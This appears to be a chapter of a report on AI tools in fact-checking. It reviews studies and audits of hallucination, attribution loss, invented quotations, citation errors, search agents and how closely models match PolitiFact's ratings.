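*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports the test closest to a fact-checker's own work. The researchers collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM in July 2025, and to ChatGPT, running GPT-5, in August. NotebookLM retrieves passages and cites them, and ChatGPT's Projects feature also uses retrieval. Gemini was given all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set.

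The five queries ran from broad to specific:

- the main arguments for banning TikTok
- a summary of the discussion in the "top 5 comprehensive documents"
- the executive or national orders that the parties argued over in court
- a comparison of the Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* with a *Washington Post* article about the case
- the arguments for a ban in that ruling, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers

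The researchers ran each query on sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, always including the ruling and the *Post* article. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 files, so they did not test it on the largest set. One researcher then read every response sentence by sentence and coded the type and severity of each hallucination.

Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30%, contained at least one.

| Tool | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
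|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about the counts behind the two figures of 40%. Its methods section gives ChatGPT 10 responses and Gemini 15, but its results section reports 4 flawed responses out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT. The methods section is probably right, since its counts fit both ChatGPT's upload limit and the paper's figure for "alarming" hallucinations. Multiplying four flawed responses from ChatGPT, six from Gemini and two from NotebookLM by each tool's average in the table gives a total of 36 hallucinations. Hagar and colleagues classed five of them as "alarming" and put their share at 14%, which is 5 ÷ 36. If the ChatGPT and Gemini counts were swapped, the total would be 31 and the share 16%.

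"Alarming" meant content that was fundamentally distorted or made up. In one response, ChatGPT said American lawmakers were reciprocating Chinese policy with a TikTok ban, which the document it cited did not mention. Another 50% of the hallucinations were "moderate", meaning clearly false but plausible, and the rest were questionable details added to correct information. The paper adds the alarming and moderate grades and reports that 64% of the flawed responses contained inaccuracies or tangents. But that figure is a share of the hallucinations, so the share of responses with a serious error could be higher or lower.

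NotebookLM's 13% is only two responses out of 15. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap this wide between NotebookLM and the other two would occur by chance about 15% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because it treats responses to the same five queries as independent. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional and say the sample cannot establish precise error rates.

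The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to retrieval with explicit citations. Retrieval alone can't be the reason, since ChatGPT used it too. The citations, the underlying model or Google's instructions to it may have helped, but the researchers could not separate their effects. Their advice that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt is therefore a reasonable guess that needs a larger test.

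ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated at every set size when comparing the ruling with the *Post* article, including with the set of 10 documents, so length does not explain all the errors. By the counts in the methods section, that query produced five of their ten flawed responses. A checker who narrows the set to a few files may still get a bad answer to a question about two of them.

### Invented descriptions and attribution loss

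Few of the errors were wrong names or numbers. Most were interpretations that the documents did not justify. Hagar and colleagues describe two main patterns but do not report how often each occurred.

In the first, a tool described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in the text, for example by calling an article "written for a general audience" or a filing "intended for legal practitioners". An invented example shows how little has to change:

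- Source: "The company asks the court to suspend the law."
- Answer: "In a filing meant to reassure investors, the company asks the court to suspend the law."

The request to the court is accurate, and a checker can verify it, but the model added the detail about reassuring investors. Such a detail can seriously mislead fact-checkers, because they use a document's purpose to decide how far to trust it. If an answer describes a ministry's evaluation of its own scheme as an independent review for parliament, the checker may give its employment figures more weight than they deserve. The test may have encouraged such descriptions somewhat, because a query about the most comprehensive documents invites the model to characterise them.

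The other pattern is attribution loss, which means turning what a named person said or believed into a plain statement of fact. In the TikTok study, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Another invented pair of sentences shows the change:

- Source: "Senator Smith told the hearing she believed the app let Beijing track American teenagers."
- Answer: "The app lets Beijing track American teenagers."

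Sometimes the tools hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as" but still didn't say who held the view. Legal documents offer many chances for this error because a ruling may set out each side's case over several pages before the court gives its own view. If a model drops "the government argues" from a sentence in those pages, it presents one party's argument as a finding.

Lost attribution can lead a fact-checker to treat a claim as evidence for itself. Suppose the checker is investigating whether the app tracks teenagers and gives the model a transcript of the hearing where the senator said it does. If the model drops the attribution, its answer presents her claim as something the documents establish and cites her own speech. The checker could easily mistake this for confirmation from another source.

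Hagar and colleagues recommend asking who made each statement, whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, and whether the text supports any description of the source. These checks take longer than matching a date because the checker has to read around the cited sentence to find the speaker, and may have to go back several pages.

The TikTok study had one coder throughout, unlike Peters and Chin-Yee's study. This is a weakness because judgments about unsupported statements can vary between coders. Two people will usually agree that a date is wrong, but they may well disagree about whether "intended for legal practitioners" is an invention or a fair inference from a court filing. The TikTok study therefore gives good examples of these errors but uncertain rates.

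### How automatic support checkers work

Software can do part of this comparison. An automatic support checker estimates whether a source backs each statement in a text. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. It takes the text one sentence at a time.
2. It finds the sentences in the source that bear on that sentence.
3. It decides whether they back the sentence. If they don't, it names the type of error, explains it and proposes a correction.

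The system sorts errors into six types. A sentence can have the wrong action, the wrong person or thing, or the wrong circumstances, such as a date or place. It can have a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or get the link between two events wrong, as when "the office hired staff after applications doubled" becomes "applications doubled after the office hired staff". It can also add information from outside the source. Turning a prediction into a fact counts as a wrong action, as when "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew".

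To train the checker, Bai and colleagues had larger models, including GPT-4o, write accurate texts about news and encyclopedia articles and then insert errors into those texts. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 15,660 of these examples. On 519 further examples that people had verified, the version built on Qwen3 averaged 92% across the six error types and the error-free texts. GPT-4o reached 65% at best. GPT-5 reached 49%, partly because it recognised 41% of the error-free texts as error-free.

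The 92% score overstates the checker's accuracy, because the same process planted the errors in the training examples and the test. The score fell to 82% when DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors instead. On FRANK, a collection of texts in which people had marked the errors, the checker scored 77% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%, even though they only had to judge whether a text contained an error. GPT-5 did slightly better than the checker on average across six other collections. A newsroom considering such a checker should expect accuracy closer to the FRANK result, with a fair number of missed errors and false alarms.

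The checker can miss omissions because it starts from the sentences in the model's answer. It would pass all six sentences of the refugee-scheme summary without detecting that the page on admissions was missing. To find such gaps, a program has to start from the source, as Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method did with only modest success. None of the six error types covers information left out altogether. The system can catch a loss within a sentence, such as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue", because what remains is still a statement it can test. Even there, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the models building their examples had trouble telling incomplete statements from legitimate simplification.

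When a model drops an attribution, its claim can still be checked, but the matching passage in the source contains almost the same words. If the source contains "Senator Smith said the app tracks teenagers" and the model writes "the app tracks teenagers", a checker will find the claim in the source and may pass it. To catch the error, the checker has to treat the senator's statement as insufficient support. InFi-Check has no separate category for this error, although training on examples of forecasts rewritten as facts might help.

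Many public rankings of models rely on these checkers, so the checkers' limits affect the rankings too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge because existing detectors were inadequate. FaithJudge gives the judging model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked, which makes its decisions more reliable.

### Results for newer models

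The three tools in the TikTok study have changed since the summer of 2025, and more recent figures come from tests with other kinds of questions. Google's FACTS Grounding tests models on long answers based on a document. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, automated judges first decide whether an answer addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports it. An answer with one unsupported sentence should therefore fail.

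In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025), the two models named in the TikTok study did well by comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 69.6%. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro passed 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and GPT-5.1 only 50.0%. The best score had barely moved by March 2026, when GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. An answer can also fail by not addressing the request, so the remaining 24% is not a hallucination rate.

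Closed models look better in tests with trap questions than open models do in Roig's study. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) placed material at the beginning, middle and end of each model's input and asked about a metric that the target document did not contain. The score is the share of answers in which the model did not make up evidence for that metric.

| Model | Avoided making up evidence |
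|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (run as an agent) | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

With 204 questions, the gap of a point or two between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro means little. The gap between two Claude models is much larger, although only one of them ran as an agent. Even the open models in the table did better than most of the models Roig tested, but the questions and documents differ too much to attribute this to progress alone.

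The only correct response to a trap question is that the document does not give the answer. A model can answer every trap question correctly and still present a senator's opinion from the document as fact. Neither HALC-Bench nor Roig's trap questions would detect that error, and FACTS Grounding would detect it only if its judges noticed the missing speaker. The improvement since 2025 is good evidence that the best models now invent less when a document lacks the answer, but there is much less evidence about attribution loss.

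### Invented quotations in print

Hagar and colleagues conclude that models invent interpretations rather than facts, but several of the hallucinations they found contained made-up quotations. Made-up quotations are especially serious in journalism because they attribute words to real people who never said them, and three cases from 2026 show that even experienced writers can miss them.

The technology site Ars Technica published an article on 13 February about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer about whom an AI agent had written a hostile piece. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him, Harrison Dupré recounts in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars withdrew the article two days after publication. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to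 TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

The reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site, said he had been working in bed with a fever. He had tried to extract exact quotations from a blog post by Shambaugh with a tool based on Claude Code. When the tool failed, he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". He did not check the quotations against the post before publication. The site later dismissed him.

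ChatGPT had the full text of the only source, a single blog post, so the problem didn't come from a failed search or an enormous prompt. A paraphrase of the post might have been acceptable without quotation marks. Searching the post for each quotation would have exposed the problem in seconds, and a simple program could check every quotation in a draft the same way.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, used AI tools to summarize reports and worked from the summaries instead of the originals. He said he had trusted the summaries, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Fifteen of his 53 posts contained quotations that AI had generated or that he had otherwise fabricated, and the publisher Mediahuis suspended him. Euronews's *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the number of quotations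 in the dozens.

Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR article's writer, whom he had misquoted, rejected this because she could find no original remark that he could have paraphrased. He had also quoted eight people from a publication in which none of them appeared. The case resembles what Spitale and Germani predicted about reused summaries, except that Vandermeersch misused summaries he had made himself.

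Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and took responsibility for them. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, but his statement does not establish whether the models' input included the quoted works.

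The people misquoted could easily recognise some of the errors. The journalist Kara Swisher said she had never made the remark about language models that the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her were not in her own book and were also wrong about the science.

Others would be harder for a checker to catch. The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed the first part of his quotation but said he had not used the exact words of the second, although the ideas were in keeping with his work. A checker who knew his views might have accepted it. A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. A web search for her words could have appeared to confirm the quotation, and only checking the book would have revealed the error.

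## Searching the web for evidence

Before fact-checkers can ask a model about a document, someone has to find it. To check the claim that asylum applications doubled, someone has to find the migration office's table among news reports, old press releases and posts that repeat the claim. Fact-checkers can now use a search agent for this, which combines a language model with a search engine and can run several searches before it answers.

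Given the asylum claim, an agent works roughly as follows:

1. It turns the claim into queries, such as "asylum applications by year migration office".
2. It reads the titles and snippets that the search engine returns and chooses pages to open.
3. It extracts the passages that bear on the claim and adds them to its input.
4. It writes an answer and attaches citations.

If the passages aren't enough to judge the claim, the agent can try new queries. However, an early mistake can go uncorrected through all the later steps. An agent that searches for the wrong claim may choose good pages, quote them accurately and cite them properly, and still mislead the checker.

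### Turning the claim into queries

People search for the wrong claim too. In November 2025, PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. One sentence read, "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony." PolitiFact reported that this appeared wrong because the medicine prize had come first in recent years. Another writer then called the sentence a hallucination.

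Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for fifteen years, tells the rest of the story in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. He checked the sentence with the paid version of Claude, using Deep Background, a set of instructions about 3,500 words long that he had written for language models. The first round of searches found a ceremony programme that listed physics first. The second found that the committees announce the medicine prize first but the ceremony begins with physics, which probably caused the confusion. Caulfield confirmed the order from video. PolitiFact then checked with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

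Caulfield suspects that the original checker read "presented" as "announced". A search for the announcement schedule would then have returned an authoritative page that seemed to prove Grokipedia wrong. He doesn't know what PolitiFact searched for, but the explanation is plausible. Grokipedia cited no source, so a fact-checker could not have relied on its sentence whether or not it was correct. The free version of Google's AI Mode also confused the order of presentation with the order of announcement, while the paid version answered correctly.

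Models can also misread a claim on their own. In an experiment in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), GPT-4o checked a claim that "the first shark attack" took place at Old Orchard Beach, Maine, on 30 June 2024. The claim came from a machine-written story about a series of attacks that summer, and "first" meant the first in that series. GPT-4o took it to mean the first in Maine's history and called the claim false because the state had a fatal attack before then.

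Sometimes the query contains a falsehood. Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot recognized the false premise, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The full test put 30 such questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were better than the search engines at avoiding the false claims, though the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

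A model can also turn up something the checker had not thought to ask about. Caulfield describes a post calling the walls of Benin the largest archaeological phenomenon on the planet. Someone checking the post would naturally search for the size of the walls. When Caulfield uploaded the whole post to the paid version of AI Mode, it identified the post's picture as wrong.

### Choosing pages

Most published examples of bad page choices come from two 2025 audits. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in CJR in March, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October.

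A search tool may cite a copy of an article instead of the original. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten queries, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. *USA Today* blocks the program that collects pages for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. A fact-checker needs the original because a copy may lack later corrections.

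Old pages cause more serious errors. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, its answer relied on a 2006 BBC article and described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way. In late May 2025, after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, and Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer. For the asylum claim, a page from before July would describe the old way of counting renewals, and a reader could not tell from it that the method had since changed.

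Some pages are current but unsuitable as evidence. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without saying so. Gemini cited the Kremlin and a Russian embassy on how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages, which the people interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues did not accept as evidence.

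### Extracting the right passage

An agent may open the right page but use the wrong part of it, or merge details from several pages. Caulfield calls this merging conflation and considers it much more common than pure invention. One of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, described one season finale of the television series *Lost* using scenes from another.

The more pages an agent opens, the more text the model has to search through for the relevant sentences. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested how much the extra text affects a model's verdicts. They gave five open models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. They then hid the evidence in irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts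 ran from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the evidence appeared at eleven positions from beginning to end.

The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The last three columns show the lowest accuracy across the four prompt lengths. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence only | Evidence first | Evidence in the middle | Evidence last |
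|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the evidence in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt than with no evidence. Accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew, and it was usually highest with the evidence at the beginning or end. But Qwen3 32B, the steadiest model overall, had its lowest score in this table with the evidence last, and both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

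Roig's tests had already linked longer inputs to more invented answers when the documents did not contain the answer. In this study, longer inputs also led to worse answers when the answer was present. The percentages won't carry over to the agents of late 2026, which run on much stronger models. But an agent checking asylum figures would be reading page after page of other asylum figures, which should be harder to ignore than text about llamas. A checker who doubts an agent's answer can paste only the key passage into a new conversation and ask again.

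### Attaching citations

Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in the EBU study, described many links as "ceremonial citations" that gave an impression of research but did not support the claims beside them. In an answer to the Swiss broadcaster SRF about China's exports, ChatGPT included many numbers that were in neither source it cited. Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The others included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

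In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A checker will notice a dead link in seconds, but it takes much longer to read a working page on the right subject and find that the claim isn't there.

A model can also treat a failed search as evidence that something didn't happen. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on GPB's site and answered that, according to the site, he had not.

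### Fewer blanks, more mistakes

Yao and colleagues measured how seeing search results helps and hurts a model's fact-checking. They had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts that contained deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 checkable claims by hand. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o then assessed each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results. The researchers checked its assessments with their own searches.

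| GPT-4o's assessment | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Right, but for a wrong reason | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

With search results, GPT-4o assessed 203 more claims: the number it got right rose by 144 and the number it got wrong by 59. The share of its assessments that were wrong rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. For a fact-checker, a wrong assessment is a much bigger problem than no assessment, which only leaves the claim for a person to check.

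With search results, GPT-4o correctly assessed 70% of the false claims, up from 38%, but only 67% of the true ones, down from 87%. This suggests that some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to answer "false", which raised its overall accuracy because 76% of the claims were false. A program that called every claim false would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search results. Search would have raised accuracy less on a more even mix of claims.

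Irrelevant search results led to 55 of the 92 wrong assessments. In one case, a snippet naming a different Chopin concerto led GPT-4o to reject a claim about what the pianist Bruce Liu had played in a competition final. Faulty reasoning led to another 27. In one answer, GPT-4o first said, wrongly, that Aryna Sabalenka was not the second seed at the Australian Open, then went through the evidence and ended, "Therefore, the claim is accurate."

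The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still assessed 74 of them. In one answer it described what "the provided snippets" indicated, although it had received none. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have encouraged guessing, since it introduced the search results even when the list was empty. Most of the guesses were right, again partly because many of the claims were false.

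The experiment used each claim as a single query and showed the model only short extracts. A current agent can rephrase a query and open the pages, so irrelevant results should cause fewer mistakes. How much search helps also depends on the product. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that, on claims from PolitiFact, search moderately improved OpenAI's models, while Google's rarely found relevant citations.

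### What the two audits counted

The Tow Center tested whether tools could find the source of a quotation. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

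ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites, so the tools could not always answer correctly, but their answers could have indicated this. The researchers ran each query once and counted only sourcing errors. They did not measure whether the tools' statements about the world were true or lacked context.

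In the larger EBU and BBC study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31%, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%, and an answer could have more than one of these problems.

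| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |

Gemini's sourcing problems raised the overall figure considerably. Across the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant problem. The test may partly explain Gemini's result, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other sites or giving no link. A checker who doesn't make that request may see fewer such attributions. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they knew the material well but had a stake in the outcome.

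Some omissions of context reversed the meaning of a figure. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A fact-checker could find both 25 and 219 in the source and still publish a badly misleading claim.

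The study also found that the assistants made significant errors in separating opinion from fact in 6% of the answers, a rough rate for problems that include missing attribution. Copilot, for example, took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.

A repeat of part of the BBC's earlier research showed some improvement. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with missing context fell from 22% to 13%. The comparison is rough because the first round used some paid versions and the second used only free ones.

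### Tests from 2026

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says EBU members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have been repeated by December 2026. The best newer figures are for Google's AI Overviews, which the startup Oumi tested with 4,326 searches at the request of *The New York Times*. The Miami Herald reports that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it moved to Gemini 3.

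The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of questions for measuring factual accuracy. Google objected that they don't represent what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept a question only if it had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered it incorrectly. The last condition made the questions harder than usual, at least for older models. But because the answers don't change, outdated pages, which caused so many of the errors in the EBU study, were less of a risk. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the Overviews handle breaking news.

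Fact-checkers do much of their work on breaking news, where a search agent has little to find until someone has investigated. In 2026, Full Fact tested chatbots on claims its staff were checking. Grok and one Gemini model correctly debunked claims about two subjects after Full Fact's articles had appeared online, and cited those articles. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

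Missing context also remains a problem. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

### Two practitioners, two conclusions

Meghan Herbst, who checks facts at WIRED before publication, uses Google to look up the statistics, quotations and news events that give an article its background. In *AI Just Isn't Right* (titled *Prove Me Wrong* in the magazine's July/August 2026 issue), she estimates that the AI Overviews she sees there are unusable about a third of the time. This is her professional impression, not a count. It need not conflict with Oumi's 9% error rate, because background facts in journalism change more often than SimpleQA's answers, and a checker may reject an answer that is true but badly sourced.

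Her use of the two audits is less convincing because she overgeneralises their findings. She cites the Tow Center's 60% and the broadcasters' 45% as rates at which AI is wrong, and concludes that it "could be wrong about half the time". The Tow Center's figure measures how often tools failed to identify an article, and the broadcasters' figure includes sourcing and context problems in answers that may have been accurate. Only 20% of the answers in the broadcasters' study had significant accuracy problems.

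Herbst also gave an old hiring test to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It asks applicants how they would check a story about an alleged robocalling kingpin. Claude and Gemini laid out reasonable plans and noticed possible legal problems. ChatGPT offered to mark up the story and produced a paragraph that wasn't in it. When Herbst gave the models a real passage whose facts were easy to look up, none of the four checked any of the facts. The hiring test mainly asked for a plan, so plans were to be expected, but the failure to check the real passage is a fair criticism of the free tools.

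Caulfield reached nearly the opposite conclusion with an agent he had built. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (23 November 2026), he describes running it overnight on 82 photographs from X. It wrote a short, sourced check of each. He called the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do", and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a largely automated process.

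His examples are impressive. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that dated their first meeting to around 2009. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would come out in June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph from a 2023 film set, in which he wears different clothes. It matched the two pictures by the paper in his hand and the truck behind him.

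Caulfield still says that the output "requires human validation". The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in images from some AI systems, so he added that check to a few results by hand. He does not name the model behind the agent or give an error rate. He built the tool and chose the examples himself, so they show what an agent could find in November 2026, but not how often it was wrong. To measure that, a newsroom would have to test an agent on claims that nobody had yet checked, since many of the 82 results relied on existing fact-checks.

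Herbst's best argument is about facts that no search agent can find. She has had to find out whether a Burger King stood at a particular Los Angeles intersection in 1979, and has spent over an hour on the phone with a grieving widow. By contrast, Caulfield's photographs and much of the evidence about them were already online.

Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single assistant's answer thoroughly could take several hours. Even at ten minutes each, checking the 82 photographs would take one person almost 14 hours.

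## Rating claims: how closely models agree with professional fact-checkers

Once fact-checkers have the evidence, they have to rate the claim. This is harder than checking it word for word, because a literally accurate claim can still mislead. The asylum total, for example, rose from 8,000 to 16,000, but only after the migration office began including renewals. PolitiFact's six labels allow for such cases.

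| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Fact-checkers use the middle labels mostly for claims that leave out relevant facts. The asylum claim might be Mostly True if 1,000 of the 16,000 applications were renewals, but Mostly False might be fairer if 7,000 were. The checker has to decide what listeners would have understood and how much the missing fact would have changed their minds.

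In *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, Abels (2023) gave ChatGPT 40 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. ChatGPT chose the same rating as PolitiFact half the time. It rated a claim about George Washington's smallpox vaccinations False because his troops had received an older form of inoculation.

### Scoring a model label by label

Most tests treat the fact-checkers' rating as correct and count how often the model matches it. For example, if fact-checkers have rated 100 claims, the model rates the same claims and its score is the percentage of ratings that match. That single percentage can hide a serious weakness in the model.

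| Fact-checkers' rating | Model: False | Model: Half True | Model: True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Half True | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| True | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

The model matches the fact-checkers on 74 claims. Three measures show how well it does on each label:

- precision = the model's correct uses of a label ÷ all its uses of that label
- recall = the model's correct uses of a label ÷ all claims to which the fact-checkers gave that label
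- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 54 ÷ 68 = 79% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% | 0.84 |
| Half True | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 0.29 |
| True | 16 ÷ 24 = 67% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 0.73 |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a model can't score well by using one label for nearly everything. Macro-F1, here 0.62, is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. It gives Half True as much weight as False, although the fact-checkers used False three times as often.

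Macro-F1 does not measure how far a wrong label is from the correct one. Rating a Half True claim Mostly True counts as much against a model as rating it Pants on Fire, though an editor would consider the first rating debatable and the second a serious mistake.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025). The models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, date from 2024 and early 2025. Each rated 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models received each claim and the name of whoever had made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "Not enough information".

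The researchers varied the help a model received, and some models could search the web. In the curated condition, a program retrieved the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles and added them to the prompt. The table gives macro-F1 for ten of the models, and its scores for the curated condition are from prompts with six summaries. For the two GPT-4o models, the scores with web search come from separate search versions.

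| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
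| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

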